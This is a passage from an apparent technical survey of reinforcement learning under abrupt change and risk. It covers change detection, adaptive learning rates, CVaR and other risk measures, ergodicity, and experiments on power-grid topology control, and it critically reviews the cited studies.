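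Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, studied this trade-off between reward and detection in a simulated warehouse with room for five items. They assumed that the controller did not know the demand distribution, so their detector tracked daily income. For an expected rise in income, each day adds

R − μ₀ − ησ₀

to the score, where R is the day's income and μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of income in normal times. The setting η determines how much change the detector tolerates. For an expected fall, the detector uses a mirror image of this rule.

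They used Q-learning to find the policy that earned the most before the change, then compared it with one that kept the warehouse full. The table gives the average delay in days over 10,000 simulated runs. In each case, false alarms occurred in about 1% of runs or fewer.

| Average daily demand | Warehouse kept full | Highest-earning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, rising to 4 | 19 | 175 |
| 1.5, rising to 3.5 | 13 | 95 |
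| 2, rising to 3 | 63 | 344 |
| 4, falling to 1.8 | 96 | 228 |
| 3, falling to 1 | 49 | 165 |

The gap depends partly on how well the detector is tuned. In the last case, a lower η reduced the delays to 17.5 and 22 days with similar false-alarm rates. For a rise in demand from 1.5 to 3.5, it reduced the delays to 12 and 35 days. A full warehouse was still faster in every case tested.

Chen and colleagues then used two thresholds. The controller normally follows the highest-earning policy, but when the score passes the lower threshold, the controller fills the warehouse to gather better evidence. It then returns to the highest-earning policy if the score falls again, or starts learning a new policy if the score passes the upper threshold. This earned more in total than a single-threshold method that never filled the warehouse to gather information. The test included only one change, a permanent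 one after 1,000 days, so the controller had plenty of time to learn what was normal. A controller facing frequent brief shocks might never get such a baseline.

In the warehouse, stock absorbs a surge and also lets the controller observe it, and spare server capacity works similarly. A server that can finish 100 requests a second has the same throughput at a demand of 120 as at 200, so a controller that observes only throughput cannot measure the size of a surge once the server is fully loaded. The operator can measure arrivals directly, which is simpler than changing the policy, but a shop often cannot count the customers who left without buying.

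### Adapting quickly without chasing noise

Once conditions have changed, the controller has to replace its old estimates. Many learning rules do this by moving a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + α(measurement − old estimate).

Suppose demand jumps from 700 to 900 requests a second, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 50.

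| Fraction α | Steps to close 90% of the gap | Standard deviation of the estimate in calm times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 29 |

After a surge, a controller that learns slowly runs too few servers for hundreds of steps, while one that learns quickly keeps up but also starts and stops servers in response to random variation. A change detector can ease this tradeoff by raising the learning rate α only after an alarm, though each false alarm makes the estimate noisy for a while.

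Some controllers keep their parameters fixed after training and adapt by using a record of recent experience. They face the same conflict when deciding how much of that record to rely on. Run and Ding point out that old experience can become misleading after a change and then useful again when earlier conditions return. For example, if surges recur every Monday, a controller that erases its record after each one has to relearn how to handle them every week.

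Researchers measure the total cost of falling behind as **dynamic regret**. Let ρ*(e) be the highest average reward possible while condition e lasts, eₜ the condition at step t and rₜ the reward the controller earns. Over T steps, dynamic regret is

D(T) = Σ (ρ*(eₜ) − rₜ).

In an unchanging environment, the regret of a good learner grows roughly as c√T, where c depends on the problem, because mistakes become rarer as data accumulate. Now suppose that K abrupt changes divide the T steps into K + 1 equal periods and the learner starts afresh in each. Its total regret is

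(K + 1) × c√(T / (K + 1)) = c√((K + 1)T).

Over 10,000 steps, the regret is 100c with no changes, 200c with three and 1,000c with 99. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proved that an algorithm can achieve this growth rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the number of changes in advance. If shocks keep arriving at a steady rate, the number of changes grows in proportion to the number of steps, and so does the regret. The average regret per step therefore never falls to zero, however long the controller runs.

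A controller that already has a good policy for each condition only has to detect each change and switch policies, instead of learning a new one. Its regret is therefore roughly the number of changes multiplied by the loss during one detection delay. This is a strong reason to train on shocks beforehand, even if the controller also learns while in use.

Dynamic regret can understate the value of holding a reserve. In the reserve example, the highest possible reward in calm conditions is 10, so a controller that holds the reserve adds 2 to its regret at every calm step. Holding the reserve is still the better long-run policy at p = 0.02, because nobody knows when the next shock will come. An evaluator who compared regret over a calm period would therefore choose the wrong controller.

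### Limiting actions when learning is too slow

If a controller cannot adapt fast enough, an operator can restrict its actions in the meantime. Tomashevskiy (July 2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tries to predict when this will be necessary. The method represents current conditions as a list of numbers learned from recent experience and forecasts how far those numbers will move over the next ten updates. It then compares this distance with the size of past changes from which the controller recovered in time. If the forecast change is larger, the method adjusts the reward to penalise risky actions during learning, and uses a shield that tightens the limit on predicted risk and replaces any action that exceeds it.

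Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness changed at random. A violation was a collision or a dangerously small gap. The table gives average violation rates over ten random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals. The early rate covers the first 1,000 steps after a change, the tail rate covers steps 3,000 to 5,000, and the peak rate is the highest in any 1,000 consecutive steps.

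| Controller | Early | Peak | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% ± 0.7 | 8.4% ± 0.4 | 7.0% ± 0.5 |
| Reward adjustment only | 5.6% ± 2.2 | 4.2% ± 2.7 | 6.0% ± 0.5 |
| Shield only | 5.1% ± 1.2 | 3.4% ± 1.7 | 3.1% ± 0.6 |
| Both | 4.4% ± 1.0 | 5.4% ± 1.0 | 4.0% ± 0.3 |

The shield seems to account for most of the lasting improvement, but the figures are weak evidence of how quickly the controllers recover. Traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so the 1,000 steps after one change contained about 500 others. This probably explains why the unprotected controller's early and tail rates are almost equal. The peak rates also conflict with their definition as the highest rate in any 1,000-step period, because the early rate, an average over such periods, exceeds the peak rate for two of the four controllers. Tomashevskiy does not report how well the car completed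 its task, so some of the reduction may have come from overly cautious driving.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, May 2026) describes an earlier method that does not depend on learning speed. It sets a total risk budget for each run and limits the risk at each step to the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per step. If the controller has used 8 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 0.04. Dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers it further. When the trained controller proposes an action above the limit, the shield substitutes a safer one.

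Across four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The same trained controller drove with and without it, so differences in training cannot explain the result. The shield helped less in the merging task with the strongest changes in traffic, where the rate fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. The study used few random seeds and again gave no figures for task performance.

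This shield's guarantee relies on a sufficiently safe action always being available. Whether one is available depends on what the controller did before the shock. A car that has kept its distance can brake, but one that has closed the gap may have no safe action left.

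## How does a risk-averse controller differ from a greedy one and from a farsighted one?

A controller may give up some reward now to cope with a later shock because it is farsighted, meaning it gives enough weight to future rewards for the later benefit to count. It may also do so because it is risk-averse, meaning it gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. A controller can have either property without the other.

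### Time horizon and attitude to risk

In the reserve example, both immediate rewards are certain, so a controller that considers only the current step faces no risk. Adding a third action, overdrive, allows a comparison of all four combinations of short-sighted or farsighted and risk-neutral or risk-averse. Overdrive gives a reward of 13 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 10.4, and has the same shock risk as full load. The table shows the fixed policy each controller prefers over a 50-step run. The short-sighted controllers consider one step at a time, and the risk-averse ones maximise the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

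| Controller | Shock probability 0.005 | Shock probability 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, risk-neutral (greedy) | Overdrive | Overdrive |
| Short-sighted, risk-averse | Full load | Full load |
| Farsighted, risk-neutral | Overdrive | Reserve |
| Farsighted, risk-averse | Reserve | Reserve |

The short-sighted, risk-averse controller rejects overdrive because overdrive might earn nothing in the current step, but like the greedy controller, it never holds the reserve. Making a greedy controller more cautious therefore does not have the same effect as giving it a longer horizon. The risk-neutral farsighted controller also holds a reserve at p = 0.02, so holding one does not prove that a controller is risk-averse.

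### The risk calculation in the reserve example

Without overdrive, a controller at p = 0.005 chooses between full load and the reserve. The reserve always yields 400 over 50 steps. Full load yields 500 in the 78% of runs that lose no output to a shock. An outage that begins within the first 30 steps lasts its full length and reduces the total to 300, while a later one reduces it by less. About 1% of runs have two outages and end below 300. Full load averages 463, so a farsighted controller chooses it, although the reserve would have produced more in 18% of runs.

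A risk-averse controller can instead maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst share α of cases. For a return R,

CVaR_α(R) = max over z of { z − E[max(z − R, 0)] / α }.

The best z is the cut-off between the worst share of runs and the rest. At α = 0.05, the cut-off for full load is 300, and the average shortfall below it, counting runs without a shortfall as zero, is 0.92. The CVaR is therefore 300 − 0.92/0.05, or about 282. Holding the reserve gives a certain 400, so the controller chooses that instead, as it would at any α below about 0.37.

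Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler definition, the average of all outcomes at or below the cut-off. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, points out that the two definitions can differ if individual outcomes have positive probability. In the reserve example, 14% of full-load runs end at 300 or less, and averaging all of them gives 293 instead of 282.

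### What each measure ignores

The table applies other common objectives to the same choice at p = 0.005. The settings λ and β control the strength of risk aversion.

| Objective | What the controller maximises | When it holds the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Mean–variance | E[R] − λ Var[R] | λ above 0.011 |
| CVaR | CVaR_α(R) | α below 0.37 |
| Entropic risk measure | −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)] | β above 0.0135 |
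| Worst outcome | the lowest possible R | always |
| Robust | the lowest E[R] over a set of models | if the set includes a p above 0.0156 |

Mean–variance scoring penalizes returns above the mean as much as returns below it. Suppose a policy returned either 400 or 1,000 with equal probability. It could never do worse than the reserve, which always returns 400, but its variance is 90,000, so a controller with λ = 0.011 would score it at −290 and choose the reserve.

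CVaR does not depend on the size of outcomes above the cut-off. If a run without an outage earned 5,000 instead of 500, the 5% CVaR of full load would not change. CVaR is also sensitive to bad data. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that corrupting an arbitrarily small share of the data can change CVaR by any amount. If a logging error recorded one full-load run in 1,000 as −10,000, the mean would fall by about 10 but the 5% CVaR by about 200. The cut-off, called the value at risk, would stay at 300, but it does not measure how bad the outcomes below it are.

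The entropic measure uses the whole distribution, but the effect of a given β depends on the units of the reward. If the operator counted output in units a tenth the size, every reward would be ten times larger and the same β would make the controller much more cautious. Petrik considers the measure often impractical for this reason.

A controller that maximises its worst outcome ignores probability. In the worst possible 50-step run at full load, a shock follows every productive step and output is 30, whether p is 0.005 or one in a billion. A robust controller plans for the worst of a set of plausible models, regardless of how plausible each one is. Many methods let the worst case differ from state to state to make the calculation tractable. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) says that letting the worst case vary this way tends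 to produce overly conservative policies that earn poor returns when the model is nearly right.

Measures of the total return also ignore when losses occur. A run that yields 6 in each of 50 steps and a run that yields 10 in 30 steps and nothing in the other 20 both total 300. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) discusses an alternative that penalises each step's squared deviation from the average reward per step, which would score the steady run higher. The paper's own version compares each step's reward with the reward expected at that step, so it does not penalise a predictable dip, such as one caused by planned maintenance.

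### Why a controller may abandon its own plan

CVaR as calculated above is a static risk measure, because it is calculated over the whole run from the start. The best plan by this standard can look wrong once the controller has carried out part of it. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with two decisions. The first leads to a reward of 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise the controller reaches a second decision, where it can take a certain 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

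At the start, a plan to take the gamble has a 90% chance of ending at 2, a 9% chance of ending at 1 and a 1% chance of ending at −2. The worst 10% of its outcomes average 0.7, compared with 0 for a plan to take the certain 0. A controller that maximises this average, the 10% CVaR, therefore plans to gamble. When it reaches the second decision and applies the 10% CVaR again, the gamble scores −2 and the safe option scores 0, so it switches to the safe option. Measured from the start, switching lowers the CVaR from 0.7 to 0 and the mean from 1.87 to 1.80.

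The conflict arises because the controller reaches the second decision only in the unlucky 10% of cases. Viewed from the start, every outcome there is already in the tail, so the original plan maximises their plain average. To keep to that plan, the controller must raise α from 0.1 to 1 when it reaches the second decision. In general, as *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) explains, the right α depends on the states and outcomes so far. The controller therefore needs a memory of the run as well as the current state, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) also points out.

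*Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term "precommitment strategies" for the results of static optimisation. After a first shock, a controller following such a strategy might take risks with the remaining reserve just when a power grid operator would want more caution.

A static measure also needs an end date, which a cluster or a grid does not have. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes static measures as evaluating risk at a fixed point in time, and the choice of that point can change which policy the controller picks. At p = 0.005, the worst 5% of 50-step runs at full load average 5.6 per step, below the reserve's 8, so the controller would keep the reserve. Over 5,000 steps, good and bad luck largely cancel out and the worst 5% average about 8.7, so the same controller with the same α would choose full load.

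### Measuring risk step by step

The usual way to avoid abandoned plans is to apply the risk measure at every step:

nCVaR = CVaR_α[R₀ + γ CVaR_α[R₁ + γ CVaR_α[R₂ + …]]].

This nested version is time-consistent, meaning the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. It also allows the standard method of working backwards from later states to earlier ones. But it can be extremely pessimistic because it assumes bad luck at every step.

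In the reserve example, when the shock probability p is below α, shocks make up a fraction p/α of the worst α of outcomes at each step. At p = 0.005 and α = 0.05, that fraction is 0.1, so the nested controller acts as a risk-neutral one would if shocks were 20 times as frequent. It assigns 50 steps at full load a value of 188, compared with the static 5% CVaR of 282, although fewer than four runs in 1,000 end as low as 188.

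Gagne and Dayan construct a case in which a nested controller accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5. Su calls nested CVaR hard to interpret and an inaccurate approximation of the static measure. In a comparison Petrik presents, nested CVaR scored below even the risk-neutral policy on all five test problems. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) adds that step-by-step measures are more short-sighted, whereas people usually care about the risk of the whole process.

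Nested risk aversion can also make a shortsighted controller switch to the reserve at the same point as a farsighted, risk-neutral one. At γ = 0.5, a risk-neutral controller switches at p = 0.25. Nested CVaR at α = 0.05 lowers its switch point to p = 0.0125, the same as the farsighted controller's, so we cannot infer both a controller's horizon and its degree of risk aversion from one switch point.

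Most risk measures require a choice between static and nested risk. Coherent measures satisfy a set of axioms, including that diversification never increases risk. Shapiro and Li consider the coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes. Of these, only the expected value and the worst case can be rebuilt from step-by-step measures of the same kind. The entropic measure can be too, but it is not coherent because it depends on units. Petrik explains that, with discounting, the best policy under the entropic measure applies the risk level βγᵗ at step t. At γ = 0.99, this level falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 steps, so the controller becomes steadily less cautious, which is hard to justify if shocks remain equally likely.

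Shapiro and Li also show that whether a plan is inconsistent depends on the risk measure used for later decisions. For any policy that no other policy beats in every case, they can construct later risk measures under which it remains optimal. Gagne and Dayan's controller abandons its plan only because it uses the same 10% level again at the second decision.

### When the average over many runs misleads

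An expected return averages over many imagined runs, but an operator usually has only one cluster or grid. In the reserve example, this matters little over a long run. Over 50,000 steps at p = 0.005, a single run at full load averages 9.09 per step with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so it almost certainly beats the reserve's 8. Such a reward process is ergodic, meaning that the average over time in one long run equals the average over many runs. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that this holds in the long run for a system with finitely many states if it eventually settles into a single group of recurring states and does not move through them in a fixed cycle.

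When a bet is repeated, average wealth can grow even though most players lose money. A player starts with 100 and stakes everything on a fair coin in each round, gaining 50% or losing 40%. Average wealth grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical run has equal numbers of wins and losses, and each pair multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 13,000 because a few players have won enormous amounts, but the median is about 0.5 and only 14% of players are ahead.

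A longer horizon does not help, because the expected gain from staking everything only grows with time. The player does better by staking a fraction F of their wealth. The typical growth rate per round is then

½ log(1 + 0.5F) + ½ log(1 − 0.4F) = ½ log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

This is highest at F = 0.25, where wealth typically grows by about 0.6% per round. Above F = 0.5 it shrinks.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested whether a learner would fall into this trap. They trained PPO, the algorithm from the beam-line benchmark, to choose F, then ran each trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. In the first version, the reward was the money won or lost. In the second, it was the change in the logarithm of wealth, which turns multiplication into addition. In the third, the program learned a transformation from one recorded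 run. It estimated how the size of the changes depends on current wealth, then rescaled them to a roughly constant size.

| Reward used in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Money won or lost | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change after the learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The first policy did not fail by its own standard. With a million runs, its mean rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included some of the rare huge winnings, but almost every player still lost nearly everything.

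### How far the growth argument reaches

There is little evidence beyond the coin toss. The 2023 study also tested the learned transformation on two standard simulated tasks, changing the length of a part between training and testing. The transformation helped slightly in balancing a pole. In a task with a jointed arm, the standard method ended close to the minimum reward, while the modified one still worked. Each result came from five training runs. This robustness is useful, but it does not show that the transformation helped by correcting a gap between the two kinds of average.

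Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, maximise (1 − λ) times the usual expected return plus λ times an estimate of the growth rate, which avoids learning a transformation. They estimate the growth rate by taking the N-th root of the absolute value of the total reward over N steps, then restoring the total's sign. For most values of λ, this objective raised the median score on pole balancing and on landing a simulated spacecraft. But the N-th root of a sum does not generally measure growth. Sheng and Baumann describe the pole task's rewards as relatively ergodic, so the improvement there probably has another cause, such as the damping of large rewards.

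The 2026 tutorial describes a third approach, in which the learner faces the same choice several times within an episode and carries its wealth forward, so it experiences the compounding. According to the tutorial, researchers have tried all three methods only in fairly simple environments, and nobody has a principled way to measure how non-ergodic a task is.

The tutorial also opens with a delivery robot that can take a slow, safe route or a fast one with a 1% chance of destruction on each trip. The fast route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, so a controller that considers one trip at a time would choose the fast route. The fast robot makes an average of 99 successful trips before it is destroyed and earns about 8,900 points in its lifetime, a total the safe robot passes after 112 trips. If the horizon is long enough, the expected total therefore favors the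 safe route, and a farsighted controller would choose it even if it were risk-neutral.

The growth argument is also different from a preference for safety. It is based on how rewards compound, and under it the best policy is the one that makes a single long run grow fastest. In the coin toss, that means continuing to bet a quarter of one's wealth. When Baumann and colleagues trained a risk-averse learner with an exponential transformation in the 2023 study, it consistently bet nothing. A controller that maximised the 5% CVaR of a single round would also bet nothing.

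The growth argument gives no reason to hold a reserve at p = 0.005 for a cluster whose output adds up over time. An operator who cannot tolerate an outage may still want a reserve, but has to state that preference in the objective. The growth argument applies more directly if losses compound, for example if each outage drives away a fixed share of a service's customers.

### What caution costs

In the reserve example at p = 0.005, holding a reserve lowers average output by 63 units per 50-step run, or 14%. This may be reasonable for one hospital's server, but it would be a poor choice for a company with 1,000 clusters and independent shocks. Running every cluster at full load would produce about 463,000 units on average, with a standard deviation of only about 2,400, compared with 400,000 if every cluster held a reserve. Applying CVaR to each cluster separately protects the company against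 losses that already average out across its clusters. They would not average out if one storm could hit all the clusters at once.

Risk aversion can also interfere with learning. A common method for maximising CVaR runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst few per cent, so it can overlook successful strategies. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". In their maze, a short path to the target passes a spot where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses 1. The short path has the higher mean, but the longer path around the guard has the better CVaR. The worst 5% of episodes are those in which the learner met the guard or never reached the target, so the method never learns from the episodes that reached it by the long path.

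Learning can even stop completely. The method weights each of the worst episodes by how far its return lies below the cut-off. If all the returns in the tail are equal, every weight is zero and the policy does not change. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the worst share β of returns is identical and β exceeds α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²),

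where N is the number of episodes per batch. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. In the maze, up to 90% of episodes had the same low return. A cluster controller could have the same problem if its untrained policy crashed the service in most episodes.

Their remedy starts training with α = 1, which is risk-neutral, and lowers it gradually, so the learner finds good strategies before it concentrates on bad outcomes. It also simulates difficult conditions more often and corrects for this with importance sampling. The method achieved a better CVaR and a better mean than the standard CVaR method in the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task. In the server task, the risk-neutral controller could not handle an exceptional peak in requests, while the standard CVaR controller used more servers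 than the new method needed to handle it. Some of the performance lost to caution therefore comes from poor training and can be avoided.

Caution can also slow the response to a change. A risk-averse learner penalizes untried options for their uncertainty, so it stays longer with a familiar one that has stopped working. In a simulation by Gagne and Dayan, one option stopped giving rewards after the seventh trial. The risk-neutral learner switched on trial 10, and learners with α of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13. Fitting a risk-neutral model to such choices can make risk aversion look like slow learning.

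### When caution undermines cooperation

When controllers depend on each other, one controller's caution can harm the others. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, each receives 5. A player who chooses the stag alone receives −5, and a player who chooses the hare always receives 2. If the partner chooses the stag with probability q, a player who chooses the stag receives 10q − 5 on average, so a risk-neutral player chooses the stag when q is at least 0.7.

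Suppose a player values an option at its mean minus β standard deviations. The hare carries no risk, but the stag's payoff has a standard deviation of 10√(q(1 − q)). At β = 1, the player cooperates only if q is at least 0.94. Ganguly and colleagues' approximation gives a threshold of about 0.75 because it divides the shift in the threshold by the payoff spread of 10 one time too many. Both calculations show that risk aversion raises the threshold, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain just when the partner becomes less predictable.

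Ganguly and colleagues then simulated learners with different attitudes to risk over 200 episodes, against partners with 0%, 20% or 40% noise in their behaviour. At 40% noise, the risk-averse learners' rate of cooperation ended at about 0.5, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking learners stayed above 0.9. They propose leaving the payoffs unchanged and having the learner make smaller updates after it chooses the stag when its partner has been unpredictable, so that a few accidental defections have less influence on the policy.

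These figures need caution because the paper's labels contradict each other. In the noise test, a positive β marks a risk-averse learner. In the main experiment, the learner with β = 1 is called risk-seeking and chose the stag more than 92% of the time, while the learner with β = −1 is called risk-averse and chose it about 10% of the time. It is therefore unclear which learning rule collapsed in the noise test. The collapse may also have been reasonable, because if 40% noise means that the partner abandons the stag in 40% of rounds, the stag yields 1 on average and the hare yields 2.

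The Stag Hunt most closely resembles physical systems whose operators share reserves. Suppose two data centres agree to take each other's overflow, so each can keep fewer spare servers. If one becomes unreliable, a risk-averse controller at the other may stop sharing and build its own reserve, and both then pay for capacity they could have pooled. The game fits a single controller facing storms or surges in demand less well, because that controller has no partner and its caution doesn't make a storm more likely. The game also has no queues, stock or recovery time, so it can't be used to test whether private reserves would prevent enough damage to justify their cost.

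## What have experiments on power grids, road traffic and supply chains found?

Simulations of power grids, road networks and supply chains include the physical limits and slow recoveries that the Stag Hunt leaves out. In a power grid, the reserve is an arrangement of lines that keeps working if one line is lost. In a road network, it is room for more vehicles, and in a supply chain, it is stock.

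### How one lost line can black out a grid

Every power line has a thermal limit, the most current it can carry without overheating. A line's loading ρ is its current divided by this limit. If ρ stays above 1 for too long, the line disconnects automatically and its power flows through other lines. These may then overload and disconnect too, and this cascade can end in a blackout.

Suppose three identical lines supply a town and each can carry 100 megawatts. At a total load of 240 megawatts, each line carries 80 and seems safe. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 each and overload. When one of those disconnects, the last line has to carry all 240 and disconnects too. At a total of 200, any two lines could carry the full load if the third failed. The extra 40 megawatts raise output by 20% in calm times but leave too little spare capacity to cover the loss of a line.

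Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. They can restore a safety margin by paying power stations to change their output, or by changing how the lines connect. In the simulated grids below, each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that lines, generators and consumers attach to. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the paths the current can take and costs almost nothing.

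### Greedy control and N-1 control

*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) directly tested preparation by comparing two hand-written controllers on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Both controllers do nothing until a line's loading reaches 0.97, and can then rearrange one substation every five minutes.

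The greedy controller simulates every available action a and picks the one with the lowest maximum loading, ρ_max(a). The N-1 controller also simulates the loss of each line l after each action. Among the actions that keep every line below its limit, it picks the one that minimises

max over l of ρ_max(a, l).

If it finds no suitable action, it acts greedily. It also ignores lines whose loss makes the grid almost impossible to run. Among the remaining lines, it plans for the worst single loss regardless of its likelihood, much like the worst-outcome objective in the previous section.

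In calm conditions, with the grid intact, the greedy controller completed 99.7% of almost 28,000 days without a blackout. The N-1 controller completed all of them, avoiding the roughly 75 failures that occurred under greedy control. A controller that did nothing completed 60%. The N-1 controller took 51,716 actions, about twice the greedy controller's 25,843. It often accepted a layout that left some line above 0.97, so it had to act again at the next step.

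De Jong and colleagues next removed one line for a whole day and ran only the greedy controller. They report that it completed over 96% of days when the missing line was on the high-voltage side, although their table gives 94.8% for one of these lines. When one of the transformers linking the high- and low-voltage sides was missing, it completed between 68% and 97% of days. For most low-voltage lines, removing just that line made the controller fail almost every day.

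Finally, they disconnected a random line for four hours twice a day, choosing from six lines that the grid could run without. The greedy controller completed 81.8% of days and the N-1 controller 92.4%, so N-1 control prevented more than half of the failures. Both controllers used the greedy rule during outages, so the N-1 controller's advantage came from the layouts it had chosen while all lines were working.

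This is good evidence for holding a reserve, but doing so required unusually little sacrifice here. Rearranging a substation has no operating cost in the simulation, and the score is based on completed days, not the cost of energy. The main drawback was computing time, which was 4.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.7. In the three-line example, by contrast, the town can become N-1 safe only by using less power.

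De Jong and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate both controllers. Acting alone, the network completed fewer days than the greedy controller on the intact grid (96.3%) but more with random outages (86.3%). They suggest that the network favours common actions, which work in many conditions, over rare ones that suit only a few. A combination that used the network at moderate loads and the N-1 controller at high loads completed 95.2% of days with outages.

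### What the power-network competitions showed

The French grid operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to attract reinforcement-learning researchers to grid control. The 2020 robustness contest added an opponent that disconnected one of ten lines for four hours each day, with priority to those carrying more than their usual load. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) tested several entries with and without this opponent. A score of 0 matches the result of doing nothing, and 80 means surviving to the end.

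| Entry | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the robustness contest | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Second place | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| Third place | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| Top entry from an earlier contest without attacks | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Rule that only reconnects lines | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The entry from the contest without attacks lost two thirds of its score when attacks began. This suggests that training with attacks helps, but Omnes and colleagues point out that they had only one strong entry from the earlier contest. The entries also came from different teams using different methods.

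A high score under attack did not always mean that a controller had prepared the grid for an attack. Omnes and colleagues paused the simulation at each step and tested, for each of the ten lines, whether the grid could lose that line without an overload. The winner did best on this measure. The second- and third-placed entries did little better than the rule that only reconnected lines, so they probably earned their scores by reacting well after a loss.

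The successful entries also relied on more than learning. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that all ten leading teams in the robustness contest simulated candidate actions before choosing one, and that the fifth-placed team used no learning. In 9 of the 24 test weeks, no entry survived. Almost all of those weeks were in winter, when demand was high.

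### Learned grid controllers in 2025

In a later test on a grid with 14 substations, trained controllers still did worse than a greedy rule. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) reported the test in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, which also surveys the field. The greedy controller simulates one step ahead, while the learned controllers use PPO with γ = 0.99 and choose actions without simulating them. Each episode lasts up to four weeks.

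| Controller | Episodes completed without attacks | Average share of an episode survived under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 9.0% |
| PPO trained without attacks | 78.6% | 4.7% |
| PPO trained with attacks | 35.4% | 5.7% |

No controller completed an episode under attack. The greedy controller lasted about two and a half days on average. Training with attacks extended PPO's survival from about 1.3 to 1.6 days, but more than halved the share of calm episodes it completed. Some of that drop may come from failed training rather than caution, because van der Sar and colleagues used different training settings for the two versions of PPO, and the training curve suggests that the version trained with attacks learned poorly.

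The attacks were also unusually severe. Van der Sar and colleagues note that de Jong and colleagues had excluded lines whose loss made the grid almost inoperable, and they suggest repeating the tests with a more balanced opponent. If no available layout can survive an attack, the tests cannot show the value of preparing for it.

Restricting the greedy controller to nine actions that experts had selected for robustness produced a clearer trade-off. Its average survival under attack rose from 9.0% to 9.9% of an episode, but the share of calm episodes it completed fell from 100% to 19%. The nine actions were too few to handle ordinary changes in supply and demand.

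Intervening earlier did not help against attacks either. The attack-trained PPO controller survived only 1.7% of an episode when it intervened at a loading of 0.8 in both training and testing, compared with 7.0% when it waited for 0.99. Making frequent changes in calm conditions gave it more chances to make a mistake. The N-1 controller also waits for high loading, but it then chooses a layout that can withstand a further loss.

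Van der Sar and colleagues combined the best settings from their tests, which raised PPO's completion rate in calm conditions to 94.0% and the attack-trained version's survival to 8.6%. Dropping one change from the calm combination raised completion to 97.8%. The greedy controller still did better in both cases, but it took about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 or 3 for PPO. PPO's speed advantage may matter more on larger grids, which have far more possible actions.

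Other recent studies report large gains over doing nothing. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller in which each power line has its own learner and another learner decides which of them acts. In tests with no attacks, a version trained without the usual extra rewards for guiding learning survived an average of 5,667 of 8,064 steps on ten validation episodes, compared with 998 for doing nothing.

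Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained one policy for normal conditions and another for critical ones. They removed one to five lines, raised demand by 25% and let an opponent attack at every step. With five lines missing, the survival score was 99.1 with the controller and 0.9 without one. Oddly, the controller's score was lowest, at 95.1, when only one line was missing. Since the greedy rule also does far better than doing nothing, neither study shows whether its learned controller outperforms that rule.

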